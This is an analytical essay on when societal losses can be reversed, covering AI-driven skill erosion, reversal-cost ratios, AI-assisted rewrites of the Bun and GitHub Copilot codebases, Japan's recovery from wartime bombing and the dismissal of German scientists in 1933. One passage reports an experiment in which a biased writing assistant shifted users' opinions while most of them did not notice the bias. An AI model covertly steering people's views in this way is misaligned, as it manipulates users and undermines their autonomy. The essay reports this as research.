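Suppose an AI system reads all of a country's cancer scans, and after twenty years no radiologist can read one unaided. Patients still get their diagnoses, but the country hasn't recovered the skill. It is harder to say whether the system has replaced what the country lost or only hidden the loss.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, give a good argument that what people can do with AI can replace an ability they have lost. A programmer who relies on AI may become worse at writing code alone, but this may not be a problem if the two together write better code than the programmer ever did. People often give up some independence in one task and become better able to pursue their larger goals, as they did when calculators took over mental arithmetic.

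The occasional breakdown doesn't refute this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unaided radiologists caught 85 of every 100 cancers and the machine catches 95. If the machine is down one day in a hundred, and nobody catches any cancers on those days, the average is still about 94. Patients would be better off, and few would care who read the scan.

But the machine might also get worse without anyone noticing. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems usually give no clear warning when they fail, so users struggle to know when to trust them. If the machine slips from 95 to 75, patients are worse off than they were with the old radiologists. No radiologist can spot the errors, so doctors might find out only when the missed cancers grow.

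Good results with a machine can also hide what people can't do without it. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI tool helped students review each other's work. When the researchers took it away, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. The experiment didn't follow them for long, so it doesn't show that they had lost a skill, and they may never have acquired one.

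Whether the machine is a replacement depends on what the function includes. If it includes only making diagnoses, the machine can fully replace the radiologists. If it also includes checking those diagnoses, or continuing to make them during a long machine failure, the machine has replaced only part of what the country lost and hidden the loss of the rest. A country may not have to choose between the machine and the radiologists. In one breast-screening study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. Screening became more sensitive, and the radiologist still did the whole task.

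Buijsman and colleagues think that losing control over one's values is much worse than losing a skill such as coding. People can regain a skill, sometimes just by removing the AI, and they are more likely to notice the loss of a skill than a change in their values. In another experiment they cite, people wrote about social media with an assistant biased for or against it, and their own opinions shifted towards the assistant's. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. It is still a conjecture that such shifts build up over years. If they do, people who try to reverse them will have to work out which values were originally their own, and they will be partly unwilling to change back.

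This kind of loss also undermines the test for recovery. A machine can stand in for radiologists because patients still want their cancers found and can complain when it misses them. The test depends on people deciding what a substitute should achieve. If an AI system has changed what people want, they may sincerely report that nothing is missing because they are judging by a standard the system helped to set.

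## Reversal cost compared with available resources

We can judge little about whether a loss is recoverable from the cost of reversing it unless we know who has to pay. The US Congress could easily spend six million dollars, but a village of farmers could not raise that much. The first criterion is therefore the ratio of the reversal cost to the resources that the restorers can command within a stated period. The restorers are the people and organisations that want the thing back and have some power to work for it. If the ratio is above 1, they can't afford to finish in time.

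The cost of reversal should be divided by what the group paying for it could raise, not by the society's total wealth, because most of that wealth belongs to people who want to spend it on something else. Suppose that ending the 99-year lease of the Tanzanian smallholders' land would cost $2 million. If the village could raise $20,000 in ten years and the government could find $200 million, the ratio would be 100 for the village and 0.01 for the government.

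For Congress, the ratio for reopening OTA is close to zero, so the price isn't what keeps the office closed.

### What goes into the cost

Mielniczuk and Pi (2016), in *Reversal Costs*, define the term as the cost of undoing a decision. Undoing a societal loss usually costs more than rebuilding the thing, because people have made other arrangements since. Suppose a county wants to reopen a railway line that closed decades ago, at a total cost of 300 units:

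- 120 for rebuilding the track and stations;
- 30 for disruption, such as closed roads during the work;
- 100 for compensating people who now own houses on the route;
- 50 for benefits forgone, because part of the old trackbed is now a popular cycle path and the county would have to provide another.

An economist might object that compensation isn't a cost to the county as a whole, since the money only moves from one resident to another. But the restorers still have to find it, so it belongs in the ratio. It is important not to count the same thing twice, though. If the county pays owners the full value of their houses, it shouldn't also list the houses under benefits forgone. (Some owners may fight the railway whatever the county offers them, which is a separate problem from cost.)

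Reversing a loss can halt other necessary work, which people tend to forget when they think about the rebuilding. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case where this mattered more than the rebuilding itself. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig, and the code kept producing memory bugs that another language, Rust, would mostly have prevented. Sumner estimated that rewriting it by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which the team couldn't have fixed bugs or security holes or added features. He considered that pause unacceptable.

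### Unable or unwilling

The ratio can be too high because the restorers have too little money, or because the people who control the money won't release it. Calculating the ratio with both the most that could be raised and the amount likely to be spent helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose restoring the county's railway costs 300 units, and the county could raise 60 units a year by putting up taxes but will probably spend 20. Over ten years, the ratio is 300/600, or 0.5, using what the county could raise, and 300/200, or 1.5, using what it will probably spend. The county can afford the railway but very probably won't have it in ten years. A national grant might solve a real shortage of money, but here the railway's supporters mainly need to persuade the county's voters.

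Bun's team was also unwilling, rather than unable, to do its rewrite by hand. Anthropic, a leading AI company, had bought Bun in December 2025 and could surely have paid three engineers for a year. Sumner writes that the team would never have done the rewrite without AI, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bug.

A slightly cheaper replacement can be enough to make people unwilling to reverse a loss. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives this in a model of an organisation that gives each task to whoever does it at the lowest cost, adjusted for risk. Once an AI system costs less than a human worker, the organisation never switches back, even if switching is free, as long as human costs and outside constraints stay the same. This kind of irreversibility can end if workers become more skilled, the AI becomes riskier or a regulator intervenes.

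Forecasters can also underestimate what people would accept. Becker (2025) reports on experiments at the Technical University of Munich which found that, before a new rule takes effect, people think mostly about what they will lose, such as comfort or a habit. Afterwards they think less about those losses and more about the benefits for society. Restoration is also a change, so a survey taken before it begins might underestimate how willing people would be to accept it once it was under way. But people who pay a tax for fifteen years are repeatedly reminded of what they are giving up, so the effect may be weaker for expensive restorations.

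### Why delay changes the cost

Restoration often gets more expensive over time because other things come to depend on whatever replaced what was lost. Social scientists use "path dependence" for the general pattern in which past decisions make some later choices more expensive than others. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reserves "lock-in" for the stricter case where a past choice effectively rules out the alternatives.

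A replacement can become locked in without being better than what it replaced. According to earlier political science work recounted in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), lock-in often depends less on technical superiority than on coordination, sunk costs, organisational routines and governance. After a railway closes, for example, a bus company buys more buses, employers move closer to the motorway and families buy houses on the old route. Each decision is sensible and none is meant to keep the railway closed, but together they make it harder to reopen.

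Economists use the term "switching cost" for the money and effort it takes to move from one arrangement to another. Much of it comes from small dependencies that are easy to overlook. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes moving the blogging program DasBlog to a newer software framework. The new version had to keep existing themes and news feeds working, send old web addresses to the right pages, and accept users' existing passwords.

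People sometimes raise the cost of reversal on purpose. A company that fears an order to undo a merger, for example, has a good reason to combine the two businesses quickly and thoroughly. Bocconi University, summarizing research by the economists Ottaviani and Wickelgren on when regulators should step in, notes that undoing a decision later can be costly or even impossible. It mentions the US Federal Trade Commission's 2020 lawsuit against Facebook over earlier acquisitions, including Instagram.

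Switching back can also become harder as people lose skills. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which each person works either alone or with AI. The value of work done alone equals the person's skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 with reliance on AI. Work done with AI has a fixed value, *b*, regardless of skill. People occasionally compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

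A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* is above 1, meaning that AI outperforms them. But once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, the population returns to unaided work only if *b* falls below about 0.32, with the model's standard settings. This hysteresis occurs because anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill. They have to work without AI long enough to become worth copying, and on average each must win over more than one other person before returning to AI.

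Suppose a period of low prices pushes *b* above 1 and everyone switches to AI, and then prices rise and *b* settles at 0.6. Everyone now produces 0.6 instead of 1, but nobody goes back. If someone who stopped using AI closed a fifth of the remaining gap to full skill each year (an invented figure), they would need just over four years to do as well as the people still using it. Lambiotte describes this as a switching cost that people face when they leave AI rather than when they adopt it, and that grows the longer they have used it.

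This result is theoretical, and people in the model imitate each other rather than plan. A real profession could pay trainees through the unproductive years, as medical schools and apprenticeships already do. So the model is good evidence that a lost skill may not return by itself when AI becomes a worse deal, but not that restoring it would be unaffordable.

Delay can also make restoration easier. Economic growth gives restorers more to spend, and better technology makes the work cheaper. Private citizens may also do much of the rebuilding, which is one reason Japan's bombed cities could recover with little public spending on reconstruction.

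### How a loss becomes irreversible without a physical barrier

In the railway example, restoration costs 300 units. If the county can spend 20 units a year and the cost stays the same, the work takes 15 years. If the cost of the remaining work grows by 5% a year because people keep building on the route, the work takes about 28 years. In the first year, growth adds 15 units and the county pays off 20, so the remaining cost falls only to 295.

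At 7%, growth adds 21 units in the first year, while the county still clears only 20. It ends the year with 301 units to go and falls further behind every year after that. The county can make progress only if growth is below 20/300, or about 6.7%.

| Yearly change in outstanding cost | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| Falls 5% | About 11 |
| No change | 15 |
| Grows 3% | About 20 |
| Grows 5% | About 28 |
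| Grows 6% | About 40 |
| Grows 7% | Never |

The rail line in the last row is physically possible to restore. Engineers know how to lay every mile of track, and the county works on the line every year but never finishes. A loss can therefore become irreversible even though each step of restoring it remains possible.

Waiting can have the same effect. Suppose the cost grows by 5% a year. If the county starts after five years, the outstanding cost is about 383 units and the work takes about 65 years. If it starts after six, the cost is about 402 units and grows by slightly more than the 20 units a year the county can clear, so the county never finishes, although nobody would notice anything different about that year.

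The county's budget may also grow. If it starts at 20 and grows by 3% a year while the cost grows by 5%, the work takes about 18 years rather than 28. The county never finishes if the cost grows more than about 6.7 percentage points faster than the budget.

"Never" also assumes that the cost keeps growing. Real costs rarely grow at a steady rate forever, and an old railway line has room for only so many houses. If the cost grew by 7% a year for twenty years and then stopped, about 341 units would remain, and the county could finish in another 17 years. So a forecaster needs a reason to think the growth will last, such as a housing plan that still has decades to run.

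### When AI makes restoration cheaper

In 2026 AI greatly reduced one kind of reversal cost, that of rewriting a large program from scratch. Engineers had long considered such rewrites a terrible idea. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who in 2000 called them the "single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make. Even much smaller conversions were expensive. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the software company Sentry needed about ten engineers and a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines of code to a related language, at an estimated cost of $2–4 million.

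Sumner writes that until very recently the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. He moved Bun's 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Three engineers doing the work would have cost about $900,000, at The Pragmatic Engineer's assumed $300,000 each, and disrupted the project for a year.

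GitHub, which hosts software projects, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agents in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. The work took about three and a half months, including about three weeks of the lead engineer's time, and AI use cost roughly $120,000. The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, and his *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before AI agents. GitHub's publicity credited one engineer, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. The team replaced the old program piece by piece and kept releasing new versions throughout, so there was very little disruption.

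These are strong examples of people using AI to do something they would not have done without it. But both teams reversed an old decision about a program that still worked, which is easier than bringing back something lost. The old program also served as a specification for the new one. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls a codebase the most faithful specification of its product, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day. A closed institution leaves behind its rules and reports, but these record only part of how it worked.

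Sumner could also check the result quickly because Bun's test suite didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. A full run made more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Nineteen known faults still got through, all since fixed. In one, a command was inside a check that Zig keeps in finished programs but Rust removes, so the command silently stopped running. Engineer's Codex warns that AI agents miss this kind of hidden behaviour.

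Much of how an institution works is hard to observe, and there is no quick way to test whether a rebuilt one works. An AI system could probably help draft reports for a revived Office of Technology Assessment. But Congress would have to run the office for several years to learn whether legislators trust and use those reports, and it couldn't quickly repeat the trial with small corrections.

AI may not reduce the other costs either. Even if it cut the cost of rebuilding the railway by 90%, from 120 units to 12, the total would fall only from 300 to 192, because the county would still have to compensate the homeowners and replace the cycle path.

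AI could make lost skills either easier or harder to recover. In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning affects whether a population can return to unaided work, but the speed of forgetting does not. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for return from about 0.32 to 0.49, so good AI tutors might help. But AI that keeps improving also raises *b*, what people give up by working without AI. If *b* rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while tutors double the speed of relearning, a population that would have returned to unaided work now stays with AI.

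### Is the threshold arbitrary?

A sceptic could object that the arithmetic only disguises an arbitrary choice. If the railway's cost grows by 5% a year, restoring it takes about 28 years, so the loss counts as recoverable over a thirty-year period but irreversible over twenty-five. The budget is also a choice, and an opponent of the railway can make restoration look hopeless by assuming a small one.

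Stating the budget and the period makes a claim of irreversibility testable. For example, a claim might be that the county will spend no more than 20 units a year on the line, that the outstanding cost will grow by at least 7% a year, and that the line will therefore not reopen before 2056. After three or four years, people can judge whether this was reasonable by checking what the county spent and how the cost changed. They can also compare the assumed budget with what the county has spent on similar projects, which makes it harder to choose a number to suit the conclusion.

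The choice of threshold also matters less the further the ratio is from 1. Under any sensible budget, the Tanzanian village can't afford to end the lease, and Congress can afford to reopen OTA. The railway is a close case, and a forecaster should say so and give the budget and growth rate at which the answer would change.

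## Why bombed cities recovered quickly

Within twenty years of the Second World War, Japan's bombed cities were about as large, relative to other Japanese cities, as they would have been without the bombing. In 1945, most of Japan's large cities had looked far too expensive to restore. American bombers had targeted 66 of them and destroyed almost half of their buildings, about 2.2 million in all. Some 300,000 people were dead, two-thirds of the cities' productive capacity was gone, and Japan had to pay for rebuilding just after losing a war. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) established the recovery by following 303 cities through the censuses from 1925 to 1965.

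Economists had three theories about why some cities are bigger than others, and each gives a different forecast for a bombed city:

- **Random growth.** A city's size is the sum of past accidents. A city that loses a third of its people carries on from the lower figure and has no tendency to catch up.
- **Locational fundamentals.** A city's size depends on lasting features of the place, such as a harbour, a river or a wide plain. Bombs don't remove these, so the city should grow back.
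- **Increasing returns.** People and firms benefit from being near each other. A city may recover from a small loss, but a large enough one could push it past a threshold, after which people stay away because everyone else has. This is hysteresis, as in the murky lake.

If the third theory is right, a country can have multiple equilibria, meaning several patterns of settlement that would each persist once established. A temporary disaster could then move the country permanently from one pattern to another.

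### The Japanese evidence

The war makes a good test because the destruction was enormous, came mostly in five months and then stopped. The damage also varied between cities for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. About 80% of the 303 cities escaped almost untouched. The Americans spared Kyoto because they thought destroying such a historic city might strengthen Japanese resistance, and Sapporo was largely out of range. They bombed Nagasaki only because clouds hid their first choice, Kokura. The deadliest conventional raid killed at least 80,000 people in Tokyo in one night, but over the whole war the city lost 50.8% of its built-up area, which was typical of the 66 targets.

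Davis and Weinstein asked whether cities that lost more during the war grew faster afterwards. Suppose two cities were the same size in 1940, and bombing left one 20% smaller by 1947. If the loss was permanent, both would then grow at the same rate and the gap would remain. If it was temporary, the damaged city would grow faster until it caught up. The coefficient they estimated is 0 if damaged cities regained nothing, −0.5 if they regained half of their loss, and −1 if they regained all of it.

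A city's growth between 1940 and 1947 also reflects what was happening there before the bombing, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of that growth they could predict from the city's deaths and destroyed buildings.

| Period of growth after the war | Adjusted for growth in 1925–1940? | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1960 | No | −1.048 |
| 1947–1960 | Yes | −0.759 |
| 1947–1965 | Yes | −1.027 |

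After adjusting for prewar growth, cities had regained about three-quarters of their losses by 1960 and all of them by 1965. The unadjusted figure suggests complete recovery by 1960, but cities that grew fast before the war tended to grow fast after it too. If the Americans happened to bomb those cities more heavily, the unadjusted figure counts some growth that would have occurred anyway as recovery. The 1965 estimate is fairly imprecise, with a margin of error from about −0.7 to −1.35, so a typical city might still have been missing almost 30% of what it had lost. Even so, the result is very hard to reconcile with random growth, under which the coefficient would be 0.

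Reconstruction spending explains very little of the recovery. In the cities that suffered the heaviest destruction, including Tokyo and Hiroshima, populations grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Japan spent hardly any money on rebuilding particular cities, so this doesn't show that such spending is useless. Most of its aid went out regardless of location, and the four cities that received the most reconstruction money per person were small northern cities that the bombers had never targeted.

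Much of the rebuilding was private, and a family that put up a house could live in it without waiting for anyone to fund the rest of the city. A forecaster in 1945 who compared the cost of rebuilding with the government's budget alone would have wrongly concluded that the cities could not recover. When a place can be restored in small pieces that each benefit whoever pays, the cost criterion should count the resources of everyone who wants to come back. The county railway is different, because half a railway is of little use to anyone.

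Returning refugees could explain much of the recovery. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population, and most of the wartime decline came from people leaving because their homes were gone. But Davis and Weinstein argue that returning refugees can't fully explain the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where they put the dead at 20.8% and 8.5% of residents. Both cities returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer than most. Newcomers must have replaced some of the dead, even though many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors.

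Davis and Weinstein left one heavily bombed city, Kure, out of the data. Its naval arsenal had helped its population grow by 50% between 1925 and 1940. After the war hardly anyone wanted warships, and Kure shrank back to its earlier size. Leaving it out was reasonable, since the bombing wasn't the only thing that had changed, but the results therefore apply only to cities that still had a purpose.

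### Did the same industries return?

Geography might determine how many people live on the plain around Tokyo, but it seems less likely to determine which city makes machinery. If a disaster can push a local economy past a threshold, the effect would therefore probably be easier to detect in individual industries than in total population. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities for this reason.

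There was good reason to expect a threshold, because factories depended on nearby suppliers. Between October 1944 and July 1945, output fell by about a quarter at factories in unbombed cities and by just over half at undamaged factories in bombed cities. A factory owner who had lost suppliers might well have moved elsewhere, leaving the remaining firms with even fewer neighbours.

The worst-hit cities recovered. If such a threshold existed, they would have settled at a lower level while moderately damaged cities recovered. In the ten cities that had lost the most buildings per person, shares of Japanese manufacturing fell by a median of nearly 25% between 1938 and 1948, then rose by a median of 40% between 1948 and 1969.

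Individual industries also tended to return to the cities they had been in, though perhaps less completely. The estimated coefficient is about −0.66, so by 1969 a typical industry had regained around two-thirds of the share its city had lost. Excluding Hiroshima moves the estimate about 0.1 closer to −1 (full recovery), which is then within the margin of error.

All these results concern shares, which don't show a loss common to every city. Japan's manufacturing output fell by 87% between 1941 and 1946. It then took about fifteen years to pass its pre-war peak, in the early 1960s, and over twenty to rejoin its old trend, near the end of that decade.

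### The centre of Hiroshima

A city can recover its size even if its centre moves, and there was good reason to expect Hiroshima's centre to move. The atomic bomb exploded near it, killed almost everyone within a kilometre and destroyed almost every building within two. By November 1945 the city's population had fallen from about 350,000 to 136,518, and the old centre was the emptiest part. The areas more than three kilometres from the explosion had 42% more people than before the bombing, because survivors had fled there.

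Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, tracked 174 city blocks in Hiroshima after the bombing. By 1950 the old centre was again the most crowded part of the city. On the same scale as before, where −1 means full recovery, the coefficient for the blocks was −0.71 after five years, or −0.83 after adjusting for features such as altitude, soil and distance to water or a station. The recovery was therefore strong but incomplete, although the centre's share of the population had been shifting to the outskirts before the war and might have been smaller by 1950 even without the bombing.

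Natural advantages can't explain much of this, since most of Hiroshima sits on a flat river delta and they vary little from block to block. Takeda and Yamagishi built a model of the city in which people choose where to live and work based partly on what they expect to happen. They estimated that a block with 10% more workers per square kilometre is about 1.9% more productive, and one with 10% more residents is about 1.8% more pleasant to live in. When they removed these benefits of density from the model, the centre no longer recovered.

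But in 1945 the centre had no density to attract anyone. Suppose a shopkeeper in 1946 has to choose between a burned-out plot in the old centre and a shop on an intact street three kilometres away. The plot is the better choice only if customers and other shops are coming back too, and they face the same problem. If everybody expects the centre to recover, it's sensible to move there and the centre does recover, but if nobody expects it, they all stay away and it doesn't.

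Takeda and Yamagishi found that their model has a second equilibrium of this kind. In it, the old centre ends up with fewer people than it had just after the bombing, and a new centre grows at Niho-machi, near the port and the factory of the company now called Mazda. On this account, Hiroshima's centre recovered partly because people expected it to.

The model shows that Hiroshima could have settled into a different pattern, but not that it nearly did. Nobody surveyed people's expectations in 1946, and Takeda and Yamagishi estimated the benefits of density from the years 1955 to 1975, after the centre had recovered. They don't claim to know why people became optimistic despite a rumour that nothing would grow in Hiroshima for 75 years.

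They suggest several possible reasons for the recovery. The city published a recovery plan, which people could use to guess where others would build, even though the 1947 reconstruction budget was only about 2.5% of the estimated total cost. The tram network came back fairly quickly, and the ruined castle marked where the centre had always been. There was also a popular story about rebuilding from the bomb, but it's difficult to know how many people believed it at the time. The story may have become famous because the city recovered, so its fame is poor evidence that it caused the recovery. Hein (2019), in *Scales and Perspectives of Resilience*, explores how architects, film-makers, politicians and planners have all shaped accounts of the city's resilience.

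The second equilibrium can be reconciled with the finding that Japanese industry had only one, because Davis and Weinstein's later test for thresholds assumed that people respond to present conditions and did not measure expectations. If people everywhere expected bombed cities to return to their old form, every city would have done so, and the data would look as though no other outcome had been possible.

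### Where the damage lasted

Other countries' experience fits the Japanese pattern fairly well, with some exceptions. Smith reviews several of the studies in *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found that population recovered in West German cities much as it had in Japan, but that East German cities did not follow this pattern. They suggest that central planning in the East held back the rebuilding of housing. If so, bombing did similar damage on both sides of the border, and recovery differed because of who was allowed to rebuild.

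In Vietnam, Miguel and Roland found no lasting effect of American bombing on population density, poverty, consumption, infrastructure or literacy. In Laos, Yamada and Yamada found lasting harm in the north but not in the south. Cambodia is the clearest exception. According to Smith, Lin found that bombing held back development there for decades because unexploded bombs had made fertile land unsafe to farm. Farmers therefore could not start again on the same land, as people in Hiroshima could.

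A city's recovery can also hide lasting losses in some of its neighbourhoods. *Destruction from Above* (Harada, Ito and Smith, 2024) used aerial photographs from just after the war to measure firebombing damage in each neighbourhood of Tokyo. The city as a whole recovered and became one of the richest in the world, but Smith reports that decades later the worst-damaged neighbourhoods were still less likely to have a registered neighbourhood association, and their residents did slightly worse on some measures of education and work. These effects are modest and vary from year to year, so they don't overturn the earlier findings.

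A likely reason is that many original residents never returned. Relatives elsewhere often took in orphans and other victims, and developers rebuilt on the cleared land. In a survey that Harada and colleagues described in a 2019 draft, people in heavily damaged neighbourhoods were less likely to come from families affected by the raids. A neighbourhood can regain its population this way without regaining the ties between neighbours. Smith adds that the government had no programme to compensate the victims, so different policies might have led to a better outcome.

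Even in cities that recovered, some people never regained what they had lost. *Children of War* (Akbulut-Yuksel, 2009) compared West Germans who were of school age during the war with people born in the same regions between 1951 and 1960. The gap between the two groups was wider where the destruction was worse, which suggests that bombing had a lasting effect on children. On average, the wartime children had 0.4 fewer years of schooling, or 1.2 fewer in the hardest-hit cities, and exposure to the destruction reduced their adult earnings by about 6%.

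Bombs had destroyed many schools, and many teachers were absent. A city can rebuild a school ten years later, but by then most of the children who would have attended are adults. Some could study later, but on average most of the lost schooling was never made up. This loss doesn't show up in a city's population figures, and it gradually disappears from the city's averages as younger people replace those affected, even if the people who missed school never make it up.

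Disasters much smaller than wartime bombing have sometimes changed cities for longer. Takeda and Yamagishi point out that studies of shocks other than wartime destruction often find lasting effects on where people live and work. Their examples include a cholera epidemic, industrial pollution and the 1968 riots in Washington. They suggest that people tend to expect a return to normal after a war but may not after other kinds of shock. This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture, since those shocks differ from bombing in many other ways.

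### What survived the bombs

No single explanation covers all of this evidence. Locational advantages best explain the recovery of whole cities and regions. Davis and Weinstein found a correlation of 0.76 between the population densities of Japanese regions in 1600 and in 1998, although the country had industrialised and its population had grown almost tenfold in between. This suggests that lasting features of a place matter a lot. But they don't explain why industries tended to return to the same cities, or why people in Hiroshima preferred a flat, ruined block to a flat block with its buildings intact.

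Ordinary bombed cities probably recovered mainly because about 99% of their residents survived. These people knew their trades, and many had family or friends to return to. In their 2004 paper, Davis and Weinstein concede that bombing also left the land, people's claims to it and most of the infrastructure. Even in Hiroshima, the bomb delayed rail traffic by only a few hours. Davis and Weinstein also say that 80% of Hiroshima's people survived, but that figure may be too high. The city government estimates that 140,000 people had died by the end of 1945, which would be about 40% of the population before the bombing.

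Property rights alone don't seem to explain the recovery. Japan preserved pre-war ownership, but probably fewer than 10% of people in its cities owned land, and most owners near the Hiroshima explosion were dead. Takeda and Yamagishi simulated Hiroshima without the benefits of density, assuming that 20% of the population had owned land and that every surviving owner returned. The centre still didn't recover strongly. A few returning owners may have helped indirectly, by giving everybody else reason to expect the area to fill up again.

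Yokohama's history suggests that access to the land was important. The US Army took over the old city centre and kept it for nearly ten years. By the time people could return, businesses had gathered in another district with good transport, and the centre stayed there. Yokohama is only one city, and the new district may have been a better site anyway. But ten years is long enough for a replacement to become locked in, as in the railway example.

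A combination of factors probably explains the recovery best. Survivors brought most cities back, and the advantages of their locations kept those cities attractive to newcomers. Expectations mattered most when people had to choose between the old site and another that was just as good. The evidence for expectations is the weakest, since nobody measured them, but ignoring them in a forecast would be risky, especially since the forecast itself can discourage people from rebuilding.

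The recovery of these cities did not reverse the deaths, which population counts can hide. If 140,000 people die and 140,000 others move in, the count shows no loss. By 1958, Hondori, one of Hiroshima's main shopping streets, had recovered its function, but only about 28% of its shops were in the same place as before the war. The rest had opened since the bombing.

Even Hiroshima's date of recovery depends on what one counts. By 1950 the centre was again the most crowded part of the city, and by 1955 the city had more people than in 1935. But according to the City of Hiroshima, survivors and others lived in illegal housing in an area known as the "atomic bomb slum" until the 1970s, and the city dates the completion of its recovery to their rehousing. The Nakajima district, once a centre of shopping and entertainment, was never restored. It became the Peace Memorial Park, a change few people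 in Hiroshima would now want to reverse.

Physical destruction is therefore weak evidence that a society's loss is practically irreversible, even when half of a city is gone. A forecaster should give more weight to whether people still want what stood there and are free to rebuild it. But these fast recoveries don't justify confidence about other kinds of loss, because the bombed cities still had most of their people, skills and institutions. For example, a government that dismisses its scientists can do damage that construction can't repair, even if every laboratory is still standing.

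## Loss of the knowledge needed to rebuild

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law removing Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, which included university staff. More than 1,000 academics lost their posts. Their published work and laboratories remained, but in 1980 the science departments that had lost people were still publishing less than they otherwise would have, even though nearly all of the dismissed scientists would have retired by then.

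Rebuilding something can require written knowledge, tacit knowledge and a training chain that passes both on. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie define written, or explicit, knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People can copy written knowledge without meeting anyone who understands it, so it rarely disappears once many libraries hold it.

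Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people pass on by working together. A recipe may say to knead the dough until it is smooth, but an experienced baker can feel when to stop. This knowledge fades when people stop practising and dies out if nobody learns it. People can sometimes recover it, as archaeologists did when they taught themselves to make Stone Age tools. But without complete instructions, relearning a skill may be as hard as inventing it. It is also hard to tell whether the archaeologists work the way the original toolmakers did, so they may have recovered the ability to make the tools but not the original technique.

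The training chain consists of the students, teachers, junior jobs and funding that turn beginners into experts. Without it, a society can own every textbook on a subject but have nobody who can use them.

### How a training chain breaks

A training chain can break while many experts are still alive. Suppose 25 people join a profession every year, and each works for 40 years, the first ten as a trainee. The profession has 250 trainees and 750 experts when recruitment stops.

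For the next ten years the number of experts stays at 750, because the last trainees qualify as fast as the oldest experts retire. Anyone who counted only experts would think the profession was fine. After 30 years, 250 experts are still working, but this is the last date for an ordinary restart. The youngest will retire in another ten years, just as someone who starts training at that point qualifies, and anyone who starts later will lose their last teacher before they finish.

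Real deadlines are less strict, since retired people can teach and a crash programme might train beginners faster. But the chain of training can also break sooner, for example if employers stop giving beginners the simple work they used to learn on. Some living experts may also be unavailable to teach. Mayhew and colleagues describe how South Africa struggled to keep its nuclear scientists employed after closing its weapons programme. Sixteen former weapons experts threatened to sell what they knew, though they later admitted they were bluffing to get better retirement terms.

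Skills may also fade when each generation still teaches the next but the population is small. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in 2004 to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians, whom rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia, seemed to have stopped making some of their ancestors' tools. In the model, learners copy the most skilled person they know, and most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better. A large population usually has at least one learner who does better, and the next generation copies that person. In a small population, even the best learner tends to fall short, so the skill declines.

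Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the tools hunter-gatherers make depend more on their climate and food than on the size of their population. The Tasmanians may have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them. This is hard to settle from archaeology, because a tool disappears from the record whether people forgot how to make it or stopped wanting it. In a small modern profession, one can at least ask people why they stopped using a technique.

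### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

Allied bombers later destroyed many buildings at the same universities, which makes it possible to compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing laboratories. Waldinger (2012) made this comparison in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* for 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at 35 German and Austrian universities. The data include the scientists in each department at seven dates between 1926 and 1980 and their papers in top journals. The damage reports, which departments had written to get money for rebuilding, came from university archives.

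Neither the dismissals nor the bombing fell mainly on departments that were already weak. The dismissals depended on ancestry and politics, so the University of Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians, almost 10% of its chemists and none of its physicists. The bombers couldn't have aimed at a particular department, since for much of the war they had trouble hitting the right part of a city.

| | Dismissals | Bombing |
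|---|---|---|
| Short-run fall in output from a 10% loss | About 0.2 standard deviations | About 0.05 standard deviations |
| How long the effect lasted | Until at least 1980, when the data end | Gone by 1961 |
| Estimated papers lost in affected departments | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933–1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944–1980 |

A standard deviation measures how far departments typically were from the average. The average department had about ten scientists in 1931, so a 10% loss meant losing about one person. There is weak evidence that the bombed departments were doing slightly better than the others by 1970, perhaps because they had rebuilt with newer equipment.

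The lasting difference between the effects of the dismissals and the bombing is better established than the initial one. In 1950 the difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The bombed departments had also been improving relative to the others during the 1930s, so some of their recovery may have been a continuation of that trend. The effect of the dismissals remained when Waldinger excluded East German and Austrian universities, and when he accounted for bomb damage to the surrounding city.

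A 10% loss of ordinary scientists would probably have done less harm. The dismissed physicists made up 15% of their profession but had received 64% of the citations to physics papers published before 1933. Their dismissal therefore does not show that every organisation that loses a tenth of its staff will suffer for fifty years.

### Why the departments did not recover

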